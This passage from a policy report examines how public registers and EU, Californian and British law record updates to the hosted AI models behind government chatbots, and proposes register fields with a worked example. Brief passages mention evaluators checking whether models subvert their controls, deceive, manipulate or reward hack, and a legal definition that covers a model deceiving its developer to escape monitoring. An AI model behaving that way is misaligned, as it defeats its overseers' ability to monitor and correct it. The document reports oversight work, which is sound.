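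### Reasons for withholding detail

Providers have generally become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their main models after release. The index suggests that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

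This is only indirect evidence about updates. A company could publish a perfect changelog and still say nothing about who uses its models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Both are good reasons not to publish the details of how a safety filter works or how a model is trained.

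Competition and security are much weaker reasons to withhold the date of a change than to withhold its details. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a note that a provider retrained its safety classifier on 3 June. The note might prompt attackers to retry old tricks, but the provider could publish it a few weeks late and it would still help someone trying to explain a shift in a chatbot's answers. Providers probably have less flattering motives too. Formal disclosure rules, such as the triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose, would cost money to follow, expose companies to more audits and make it harder to change a model quickly.

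### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently begun showing selected outsiders information the companies will not publish. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

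METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that they are taking much of the argument on trust.

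OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the systems that control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

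The evaluators' access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

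Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge.

Some earlier contracts gave outside testers less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviewed and approved testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Contract excerpts in the same post treat the outputs of any unreleased snapshot as confidential. Testers often received early versions of a model. If the public later got a different version, testers would have needed OpenAI's approval to publish a comparison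 of the two. That comparison would help a department decide whether the testers' results applied to the model it was buying.

None of the new projects is designed to check whether a model in public use has changed since its release. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and on use inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project closest to what a public body needs. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). If those tests miss a lot, a good score at release is a weak baseline for detecting later changes.

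Embedded evaluators could also measure how complete the public changelog is, which outsiders cannot do. With access to the company's internal records, they could count the changes made to a released model over six months and how many of those the company had announced. Publishing both numbers would not reveal trade secrets.

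## Reporting duties in law after a system is deployed

Providers choose most of what they publish about updates. For some systems, European law will require them to record much of what registers lack, including test results, performance over time and serious incidents, but most of this information will go to authorities or stay in company files. The strictest duties also do not apply to an ordinary public chatbot.

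Suppose a Dutch city has a chatbot that answers questions about waste collection, parking permits and housing benefit. A local software firm built it on a hosted language model, which the firm calls through an alias. The model's provider points that alias to a new snapshot, and the chatbot starts giving some residents the wrong deadline for renewing a permit. The legal duties that follow depend mainly on the chatbot's purpose.

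### High-risk systems and the rest

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including education, law enforcement and migration. A system that a public authority uses to assess whether somebody qualifies for a benefit is high-risk, but a chatbot that only explains how to apply is not. While preparing the law, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

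The Act uses "provider" both for the company that makes a model and for the company that puts a finished system on the market. Here, "supplier" means the second company, which in this case is the software firm.

The supplier of any chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms that the recent amendments did not postpone this duty. But the notice does not have to name the model, so it can stay the same however often the model is updated.

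### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The first came out in October 2026 and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

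The postponement covers only the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set most of the requirements for them. The articles on registration, monitoring and incident reports are in other sections, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives for incident reports. Yet these duties concern high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The text could be clearer, but the most natural reading is that nobody has to register a high-risk system or report an incident with one before December 2027.

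If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits tool that a city launches this month could therefore run for three years and eight months without an entry in the EU's database. If each of its models lasted 17 months, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on AWS, the tool would need two replacement models in that time.

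The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change of design. A supplier could argue that the design is the same and only a component has changed.

### The EU database

Under *Article 49* of the amended Act, a supplier must register a high-risk system before launch, and a public body must register its use of the system before using it. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database, private companies that use the same system do not have to register their use. *Article 71* requires most of the database to be public and calls for it to be machine-readable, but does not require the Commission to keep earlier versions.

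*Annex VIII* requires the supplier to describe the system's purpose, the information it uses and how it works, and to keep the entry up to date. The supplier must also give the trade name and any other "unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable. The supplier could include the model snapshot there, but its own product number would probably meet the requirement. The annex has no field for the underlying model, past changes, test results or incidents.

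The most promising item in the database is the instructions for use, which suppliers must upload. Under Article 13 of the Act, these instructions must state the level of accuracy that the supplier found in testing and that users can expect. The database could therefore contain a better baseline than most national registers do, although readers would have to find it in an attached document.

A public body's own entry contains its contact details, a link to the supplier's entry, and summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments. The link is an improvement on the Dutch register's separate records. If 40 councils used the same system, all their entries would link to the supplier's, so one correction there would reach readers of all 40. Changes that one council made to its own prompt or settings would still not appear.

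The Omnibus also reduced the information that suppliers must make public. A supplier that concludes that its system, though used in one of the sensitive areas, poses no significant risk must still register it and name the legal condition it relies on. The supplier no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where the system is available. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

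Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see the European database's entries about law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Even the entries they see omit the description of how the system works, the instructions for use and the summaries of impact assessments. Cath and Jansen's objection that the first city registers left out law enforcement therefore also applies to the public part of the European database. Systems that help to run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are registered in national databases instead.

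### When a change is a substantial modification

One of the Act's recitals states that any substantial modification of a high-risk system "should also be registered in the EU database" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*). Recitals explain a law but do not create duties, and Annex VIII has no field for modifications.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the supplier did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose.

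Suppose the supplier of a benefits tool writes in its initial conformity assessment that it will adopt new model snapshots if they get at least 95% of 500 test cases right. A new snapshot that scores 96% is a planned change, and the supplier can use it without a new assessment. This holds even if the old snapshot's mistakes were spread evenly across claimants and most of the new one's affect self-employed claimants, unless the plan also requires a check for that. If the supplier had not planned for new snapshots and the replacement scored 80%, the change would very probably be substantial and the system would need a new assessment.

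Letting suppliers plan updates in advance is sensible, because a full assessment for every minor update would discourage them from fixing faults. But suppliers then largely decide, through their own plans, which updates need a full assessment, and the public may never see those plans. Under the Commission's guidance, a system's evolution short of a substantial modification in principle "does not have legal implications", although suppliers of high-risk systems should anticipate it when they manage risks.

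Abraham and Bucknall criticise governance frameworks for referring to "material" or "substantial" changes without making clear when a company must disclose a change or retest the system. This is slightly unfair to the high-risk rules, which include a definition broad enough to cover an edited system prompt as well as a new model. Silent updates are the harder problem, because a supplier that does not know its model has changed cannot check the change against its plan or test the effect.

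The Act partly addresses this through contracts. The supplier of a high-risk system and the company whose model it uses must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier needs to comply. Such an agreement could require notice of every model update. The Omnibus added fines for companies that breach this duty, but it does not require them to publish the agreement.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

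Article 72 comes close to requiring the repeated measurement that registers lack. The supplier of a high-risk system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which authorities, but not the public, can inspect.

The article does not prescribe a fixed set of test questions or an interval between tests. The Commission was going to set a binding template for the plan, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the main rules start. This gives suppliers more freedom to fit the monitoring to their system, but will probably make their results harder to compare.

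*Article 73* covers serious incidents, which are events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. As soon as the supplier establishes a link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, it must report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. The final deadline is 15 days after the supplier learns of the incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for infrastructure failures and widespread infringements.

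These deadlines suit drift fairly well because they do not depend on proof of the cause. Anthropic needed well over a month to trace the complaints about Claude Code to three separate changes. A supplier in that position could send an incomplete report first and the explanation later.

The supplier must also inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule helps anyone who wants to compare behaviour before and after a fault. But if the host retires or adjusts the model snapshot during that time, a small software firm may lose the evidence even though it changed nothing itself.

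The article does not require anyone to publish the reports. National authorities pass them to the Commission, and reports of breaches of fundamental rights also go to the bodies that protect those rights. When one company makes both the model and the high-risk system, it usually reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such systems. The AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds a violation or accepts binding commitments, so the public may eventually learn about the worst cases.

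The Commission published a draft reporting template in September 2025, described in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). If the final version asked for the model snapshot and the date of its last change, authorities could at least look for incidents with the same cause.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Other duties apply to the model itself, even when it is used in a chatbot that is not high-risk. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation up to date and give information to the firms that build on those models. For models released before that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

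The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta declined. The code offers a weaker guarantee than a technical standard, because only standards create a legal presumption that a company complies. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

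Signatories promise to update a model's documentation when they release a new version and to keep the old documentation for ten years. They also promise to answer reasonable requests for further information from firms that build on the model, normally within 14 days. The archived documentation would help anyone trying to explain why a chatbot changed, but the public has no right to see it, since the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the documentation.

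Companies with the most capable models, those that may pose "systemic risk", also commit to giving the AI Office a report that explains why each model's risks are acceptable. They must revise the report if they have reason to think that a change has materially undermined that explanation. If the change is deliberate, such as further training or access to new tools, they must revise the report before releasing the change.

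The rule is strong for the risks it covers, which include large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model. But an update that makes the model worse at answering questions about parking permits does not invalidate the explanation, however many cities use the model.

The same companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the code, the first report is due within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the Commission's draft guidance does not address this duty, which is separate from the one for high-risk systems.

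### California and Britain

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires companies to disclose more to the public than the EU code does when they release a model. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

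The law does not define "substantially modified", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. A new flagship model clearly does. A retrained safety filter or a shorter system prompt probably does not, although either could change how often a public chatbot refuses to answer.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents are narrowly defined and include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting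 in January 2027.

Britain has no equivalent of either law, and its duty to publish register records comes from government policy. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions that found no country with comprehensive, legally enforceable disclosure standards for public-sector AI.

Older British laws can still help. A public body must report a risky breach of personal data to the data protection regulator within 72 hours. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a public body for information it holds, and the body must normally answer within 20 working days. A journalist could ask which snapshot GOV.UK Chat used on each day of 2026. Unless an exemption applied, the answer would include more of the model's history than the EU database requires.

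### The city chatbot's new model

The table shows how these duties apply to the city's chatbot when the only events are a new snapshot behind the alias and some wrong answers about permits. The rows on high-risk systems describe the duties as they will apply from December 2027.

| Triggering event | Duty holder | Deadline | Recipient | Public or confidential | Does the chatbot's update trigger it? |
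|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody starts using a chatbot (EU) | Supplier | By the first interaction | The user | Public | No, the existing notice is enough |
| Launch of a high-risk system (EU) | Supplier | Before launch | EU database | Public, with exceptions such as law enforcement | No |
| Public body uses a high-risk system (EU) | Public body | Before use | EU database | Public, with the same exceptions | No |
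| High-risk system in use (EU) | Supplier | Continuous monitoring | Supplier's files, open to authorities | Confidential | No |
| Serious incident with a high-risk system (EU) | Supplier | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | Confidential | No |
| New version of a general-purpose model (EU) | Model provider | No fixed number of days | Firms building on the model, and the AI Office on request | Confidential | Yes |
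| Change that undermines a systemic-risk report (EU code) | Model provider | Before release, if deliberate | AI Office | Mostly confidential | Not because of wrong permit answers |
| Serious incident with a systemic-risk model (EU) | Model provider | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Confidential | No |
| New or substantially modified frontier model (California) | Developer | By deployment | Developer's website | Public | Only if the new model qualifies |
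| Critical safety incident (California) | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | State authorities | Confidential, with a yearly summary | No |
| Risky breach of personal data (Britain) | Public body | 72 hours | Data protection regulator | Confidential | No |

The model's provider must update its documentation and make the relevant part available to the software firm. The firm has no duty under the AI Act to tell the city, so whether officials hear about the new snapshot depends on the contract. A city that had built the chatbot itself, as the Government Digital Service did, would be entitled to the documentation directly.

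The city does not have to report the switch to anyone either. There is no EU entry to correct and no conformity assessment to repeat. The national register is voluntary and has no field for the model's version. A resident who missed the permit deadline could ask for the city's documents under the Dutch open government law, which normally gives public bodies four weeks to respond. If the software firm never told the city about the switch, the city may have no document to release.

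These laws may therefore require only one public document about the new model, a transparency report in California. The report would give the model's release date, but not the day the alias moved, and it would not mention the city.

If the city later used the chatbot to assess who qualifies for housing benefit, the chatbot would become a high-risk system. From December 2027 the supplier would have to register it, monitor its performance and report serious incidents. Residents could look up its purpose and expected accuracy in the EU database, but the entry would not have to show when the model last changed.

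## Register fields that would help to monitor behaviour

European and Californian law would not give residents of that Dutch city a public record of when their chatbot's model changed. The city's own register could provide one if it had a field for model changes. This reference proposes the eight fields below. No existing standard contains all of them, and they are meant only for systems built on a hosted foundation model.

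The fields are ordered by value relative to the effort required, and the effort figures are rough estimates. "Pinned" means the service always requests the same snapshot.

| Rank and field | Format | Who supplies it | What triggers an update | Information need | Value and effort | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact snapshot and host | The identifier that the software sends, with host and region, for each model | Deployer or software supplier | A new model, host or region | Identity | High; minutes | Changes to filters or software around the snapshot |
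| 2. Pinned or alias | "Pinned", "alias" or "unknown"; automatic upgrades on or off | Deployer or supplier, from the host's documentation | A change to either setting | Identity | High; under a minute | Whether the host keeps its promise |
| 3. Log of configuration changes | Time, component, one-sentence reason, new configuration number | Deployer and supplier, using notices from the provider and host | Any change to the model, prompt, filters, tools, retrieval method, routing or settings | History | Very high; minutes per change | Changes that nobody reported to the deployer |
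| 4. Planned retirement date | A date, and the host that set it | Host | A new retirement notice | History | Medium; minutes | When the deployer will actually switch |
| 5. Contact for reports | An address or form, with a promised reply time | Deployer | A new team or address | Incidents | Medium; minutes, plus time to answer | Faults that nobody reports |
| 6. Last and next test | Two dates | Deployer or outside tester | Each test or postponement | Repeated measurement | Medium; minutes | How well the system did |
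| 7. Test results | Counts, margin of error, configuration number, grader version | Deployer or outside tester | Each scheduled test and each change of model | Baseline and repeated measurement | Very high; hours or days per test | Failures outside the test questions |
| 8. Incident log | Start, discovery, cause, repair, configuration number | Deployer, with help from the supplier, host and provider | A confirmed fault, then its repair | Incidents | High; hours per incident | Faults that nobody has found |

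This order reflects the work each field takes as well as its importance. Outsiders would learn most from the change log and the test results, but testing takes a lot of work. If a person spends two minutes checking each of 500 answers, one test takes nearly 17 hours. The log takes much less time. A team that edits its prompt every fortnight and changes its model once a year would add 27 lines a year, which at five minutes a line is a little over two hours' work. If a department already tests its chatbot, as the Government Digital Service does, I would move the test results up to fourth place, because most of the work is already done.

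Engineers should copy the identifier from the software's settings, because a name typed from memory may be incomplete. Chishti and colleagues want every test result stored with a model identifier and a time, but the identifier in their example, `gpt-4-turbo`, has no snapshot date. The second field is for such cases. To fill it in, the official has to find out whether the same name could later refer to a different snapshot.

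"Unknown" is a legitimate answer there. A survey of European registers, cited by Peljto and colleagues, recommends that public bodies explain why information is missing instead of leaving the field empty. An entry such as "The supplier has not told us" would be embarrassing to publish, but researchers would then know not to treat last year's test results as a baseline for this year's service.

The configuration number connects the other fields. A team could call its current set-up C14 and move to C15 when it changes the model or edits the prompt. The register would list every test result and incident with the number of the configuration that was running, so an official could not accidentally attach an old model's score to a new model.

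A chatbot like GOV.UK Chat needs one exception, because civil servants edit its source pages every day. According to DSIT's record, the government's publishing system automatically sends each new or updated page to the chatbot's index. If every edit produced a new configuration number, the log would be unreadable. The team could record page edits in a separate dated list and reserve the log for changes to how the chatbot selects and uses pages.

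### The work of filling in eight more fields

Officials could reasonably object to a longer form. Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta (2025) propose a compulsory German register in *Ein verbindliches KI-Transparenzregister für Deutschland*, but advise against asking for technical detail about a system's data. They argue that the data vary and change so much that entering, updating and checking the details would take far more effort than the details are worth.

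That is convincing for long descriptions that somebody has to write. But a snapshot's identifier is already in the software, and an engineer can copy it in seconds. Most of the log can come from notes that developers already keep, such as the Government Digital Service's note on changing the software that connects its chatbot to Claude.

Das and Guha found that officials often leave long forms partly empty, so these eight fields would fit best as one of the optional modules they recommend. They also want registers to document changes to their own forms, which would help readers tell whether a field is blank because it did not exist yet or because an official left it empty.

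When many councils use the same product, the supplier could maintain one log for all of them. Each council would link to it and add only its own changes. Officials would not each have to copy the same notice about a new snapshot, and a correction would reach every council's readers at once.

Britain's form already has a space for each model's version, so Britain could introduce most of the first field by adding a sentence to its guidance to request the exact identifier, the host and the date the service began using them.

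### When a change happened and when somebody entered it

Alina Lorenz included a method called *bitemporale Historisierung* in a 2025 design for a national German register. Lorenz is a computer scientist at NExT, a network of public servants who work on digital government, according to the Volkswagen Foundation's *How AI transparency register can become reality*. Peljto and colleagues describe the method as time-stamping and versioning everything in the register. In database design, "bitemporal" means that every entry has two dates, one for when the fact was true and one for when somebody entered it. A date of first use is the first kind.

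Suppose that a council's chatbot moves from model A to model B. On 20 March an official enters the switch and dates it 3 March. On 10 April an engineer discovers that it really happened on 1 March. The official adds the correction, and the register keeps the earlier entry too. What readers see then depends on when they look:

| Reader checks the register on | Model shown for 2 March | Model shown for 10 March |
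|---|---|---|
| 15 March | A | A |
| 25 March | A | B |
| 15 April | B | B |

Anyone can later reconstruct all three rows. If a journalist wrote on 25 March that model A had given a resident bad advice on 2 March, anyone checking the register in April could see that the journalist was wrong but had correctly read the record at the time. If the register kept only the latest entry, the journalist would look careless.

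The gap between the two dates also shows how promptly a public body reports. In the example, the official entered the switch 17 days after its supposed date. An oversight body could calculate each department's typical delay, which would be a better measure of stale records than counting completed fields. This measure would still miss changes that nobody entered.

The British and Dutch archives of old records already show, at least roughly, when an entry appeared. If both forms also had a field for the date each model came into use, researchers could combine the two dates without either government rebuilding its database.

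Lorenz's register would have 30 fields, some of them internal. Nine cover risks and impact assessments, and others give a system's start and end dates. No field records the model's version, test results or incidents. An official could mention the model in the short description of how the system works, and the register would keep every edit to that description, but without a prompt to name the model, the saved edits may contain nothing useful.

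Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues would also exclude pilots, partly because systems in development change so often that their entries would quickly go out of date. But the register would then lack early baselines. GOV.UK Chat's 2025 trial, for example, would not have appeared. A good compromise would be to leave pilots out but require each system's record to include the last pilot's test results on launch day.

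### Choosing which changes to record

A log of every change will include trivial ones, such as a corrected comma in a prompt. If the log covers only "significant" changes, somebody has to decide what is significant. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing such wording with three triggers, each with its own duty.

A capability trigger applies when a change shifts the model's scores on a set of benchmarks by more than a defined amount. It also applies if refusals on a fixed set of safety questions change significantly, or if the model gains a dangerous ability. The provider would then have to fully re-evaluate the model, and regulators might have to reconsider who counts as its provider under the AI Act.

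A drift trigger would require the provider to update its documentation when a model's answers to a large set of prompts change by more than a calibrated threshold. For example, a model might start breaking a required data format more often while its identifier stays the same.

A component trigger would require any change to a system prompt, a classifier or another part of the system around the model to be logged within a fixed time, whether or not anybody could measure an effect.

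Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and leave open which behaviours should count and how to calibrate the thresholds. A public body that sets its own should start from the smallest change its test can detect. That was about 4 percentage points for the 500-question test of refusals, so a threshold of 2 points would produce many false alarms and miss many real changes.

The component trigger is the easiest to adopt because it needs no threshold, and the change log proposed here is based on it. However, it relies on whoever made the change to report it. The drift trigger can work without that person's cooperation, but somebody has to keep running the tests.

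Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or giving qualified outsiders private ones, to make it harder for providers to tune a model to published tests. They accept that this would reduce the problem but not end it. A department with 500 questions could replace 100 every year and compare the old and new results only on the 400 questions they share, so the rotation would not break the series.

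Abraham and Bucknall answer providers that resist such triggers by noting that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. They do not claim that the risks are the same, but the comparison shows that an industry can keep developing products under such rules. However, a language model's host may make changes far more often than an aircraft manufacturer does.

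### Who should do the monitoring

Abraham and Bucknall's plan focuses on the company that controls the model. Chishti and colleagues propose compatibility gates, which would give the main responsibility to the deployer. They note that commercial tools can already detect drift in a model's output, but that "detection alone is not governance", since someone still has to decide which changes matter and how to respond.

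I think Chishti and colleagues are right to leave that decision to the deployer. A provider cannot know that a small rise in refusals will stop parents from finding out about childcare support in Britain. But their plan does not require the deployer to publish anything. A department could discover a serious fault and fix it without telling the people who had received wrong answers.

Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues would add an independent authority that checks register entries. Software would catch some errors through selection lists and checkboxes, and staff would check that the free text was accurate, clear and up to date. If a public body did not correct a faulty entry within a reasonable time, the authority could impose sanctions, including fines. The authority would also receive comments from readers and forward them to the public body where necessary.

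This would deal with stale entries better than reminders alone. Software could also check each model identifier against the host's current list of models. By contrast, Peljto and colleagues found that the entry form of the Plattform Lernende Systeme accepted arbitrary text.

The authority should be independent of the teams whose records it checks. In Britain the Government Digital Service both develops the recording standard and runs GOV.UK Chat, so if it were the authority, it would sometimes have to correct its own records. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues conclude that Germany would have to change its constitution to create a single compulsory register, with central supervision, for the federal government and the states. A treaty between the federal government and the states could create a compulsory register sooner, but supervision would probably be weaker and more fragmented.

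### GOV.UK Chat's record, rewritten

The table below shows how GOV.UK Chat's record might look on 1 March 2027 if it included the eight fields. The host, the region and the model's three jobs come from the original record. Everything else, including the model names, is invented.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Summary for the public | An AI model writes the answers. We last changed how the chatbot works on 12 January 2027. In our latest test, 90% of its answers were accurate. |
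| Snapshot and host | `example-a-20260601` on AWS Bedrock, Ireland, in use since 5 October 2026. It sorts questions, writes answers and checks drafts. |
| Pinned or alias | Pinned; automatic upgrades off |
| Configuration log | C14, 12 January 2027, 09:30: system prompt edited to make answers about tax shorter |
| Planned retirement | 30 April 2027, set by AWS |
| Contact for reports | Online form; reply within three working days |
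| Last and next test | 22 February 2027; 22 March 2027 |
| Test results | C14, grader G3: 450 of 500 answers accurate (90%, margin 2.6 points); 20 of 500 wrongly refused (4%, margin 1.7 points) |
| Incident log | 3 February 2027: the chatbot gave an out-of-date income limit for 26 hours. Cause: a delay in updating the page index. Repaired 4 February. |

Most people would need only the first row. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues want a register that ordinary people can understand in principle, but do not expect every citizen to follow every detail. Their intended readers also include journalists, researchers and supervisory authorities. In the British form, the other rows could go in Tier 2 without making the summary harder to read.

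Peljto and colleagues cite research arguing that transparency leads to accountability only when a critical audience can interpret what an institution discloses. They also point out that the Dutch standard, the Eurocities standard and Lorenz's design all lack a field for attaching a model card (a structured description of a model and its test results). A link to a model card would help specialists understand the model, but the card would not cover the department's prompt or pages.

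The original record gives a contact address, and the rewritten version adds a promised reply time, because people cannot tell from an address alone whether anybody reads the messages. Peljto and colleagues recommend that the German platforms also explain who reviews feedback, how long it takes and whether the sender will get an answer.

### A new model, day by day

Suppose the team replaces this model in March 2027. A charity that advises parents types the same 100 childcare questions into the app every Wednesday and counts how many the chatbot wrongly refuses to answer. Nobody edits the childcare pages during these weeks.

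In one version of the register, the engineers' software automatically sends the date, component and configuration number to the register whenever they release a new configuration. The team also publishes test results and incidents there as they arise. In the other version, an official fills in the same fields by hand every four months, most recently on 1 March. All the events and numbers are invented.

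| Date in 2027 | What happens | Record with an automatic feed | Record edited by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March | The chatbot wrongly refuses 4 of the charity's 100 questions | Model A, C14 | Model A, C14 |
| Thursday 4 March | The team tests model B on its own 500 questions: 24 wrongful refusals, or 4.8%, just within its 5% limit | Test results for a planned C15 | No change |
| Tuesday 9 March | The team switches to model B at 10:00 | Model B, C15, from 10:00 | Still model A |
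| Wednesday 10 March | The chatbot wrongly refuses 15 of the charity's questions | No further change | Still model A |
| Thursday 11 March | The team edits the system prompt to make answers friendlier | C16, prompt edited | Still model A |
| Friday 12 March | The charity reports the refusals | Report received | Still model A |
| Monday 15 March | The team runs the charity's questions on C14 and C15 and gets 4 and 15 refusals | Incident confirmed; cause: new model | Still model A |
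| Tuesday 16 March | The team adds an instruction about childcare, and refusals fall to 5 | C17, repair and new results | Still model A |
| Saturday 1 May | AWS has retired model A | Model B, C17 | Model A, with a retirement date that has passed |
| Thursday 1 July | An official reviews the record | Model B, C17 | Model B, C17, with the March changes and incident added |

The team's own test missed the problem because it covered all of GOV.UK. If 20 of its 500 questions were about childcare, a rise in the refusal rate on those questions from 4% to 15% would add only about two refusals. The charity asked 100 questions on a single topic, and a rise from 4 refusals to 15 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred comparisons.

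With the feed, the charity can identify which update may have made the chatbot worse. Its results changed between 3 and 10 March, and the only logged change in that week was the new model. The team edited the prompt on 11 March, too late to have caused the change in results. If the charity includes this in its report on Friday, the team will know on Monday which two configurations to compare. The old model is still available, so the comparison takes a morning.

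The hand-edited record lists model A throughout March, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the same model had started refusing more questions. The charity might reasonably suspect that AWS or the model's provider had silently updated it. The charity could not discover its mistake from the record until 1 May, when the retirement date would show that the entry was out of date, and it would learn the true date of the switch only in July.

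The July entry would still have some value if it included both of Lorenz's dates. A researcher could then reconstruct what happened in March and see that the public had waited 114 days to learn about the new model. If the official entered only the current model's name, that history would be lost.

An automatic feed has limits too. Suppose that the charity's refusals rise again on 24 March, but the register still shows C17. AWS may have changed something around the model, the team may have made a change outside its usual release process, or the result may be chance. The feed cannot show which, but it rules out a logged change. The team can then ask AWS what changed between 17 and 24 March.

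The feed would also miss a new model behind an alias, so someone would have to follow the provider's announcements. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers publish a changelog that software can read, so for most providers an official would have to check a web page.

Readers also need automatic access to the register. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues recommend an API through which other programs can retrieve all the public fields. A newspaper could then receive an alert whenever a public chatbot's model changed, and a charity could rerun its questions the same day. Neither of the German platforms that Peljto and colleagues audited offers such an API.

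### What the public does not need to see

A full configuration log could help attackers, since it would include the text of system prompts and safety filters. The public log can leave out the text and give only the date of each change and the type of component changed. An entry such as "11 March: system prompt edited" is enough to match a change in behaviour with a possible cause.

An oversight body could hold the information left out of the public register. It would need the full prompts and filter rules, the private test questions and the chatbot's answer to each one. It could also hold incident details that contain personal data or describe a weakness the department has not yet fixed. The public incident log would still give the date, the kind of fault and the number of people affected, if known.

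Model identifiers, alias status, retirement dates, test dates and contacts should normally be public. If naming a snapshot would expose a known weakness, the department could delay that entry for a few weeks and mark it as withheld. Lorenz's two dates would later show how long the delay lasted.

Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues propose a good safeguard against excessive secrecy. A public body would have to justify each secret system to the authority, and the law would not exempt a whole sector such as policing or border control. The authority would regularly report on these decisions. The same rule could apply to individual register fields, so that a police force might withhold a model's name but still publish the dates when the model changed.

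Claims of commercial secrecy also need to be decided case by case. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues accept that trade secrets can justify withholding some information, but they do not accept that trade secrets should always prevail. A supplier may have a fair claim to keep a prompt's wording private, but not the date of an edit or the finished chatbot's test score.

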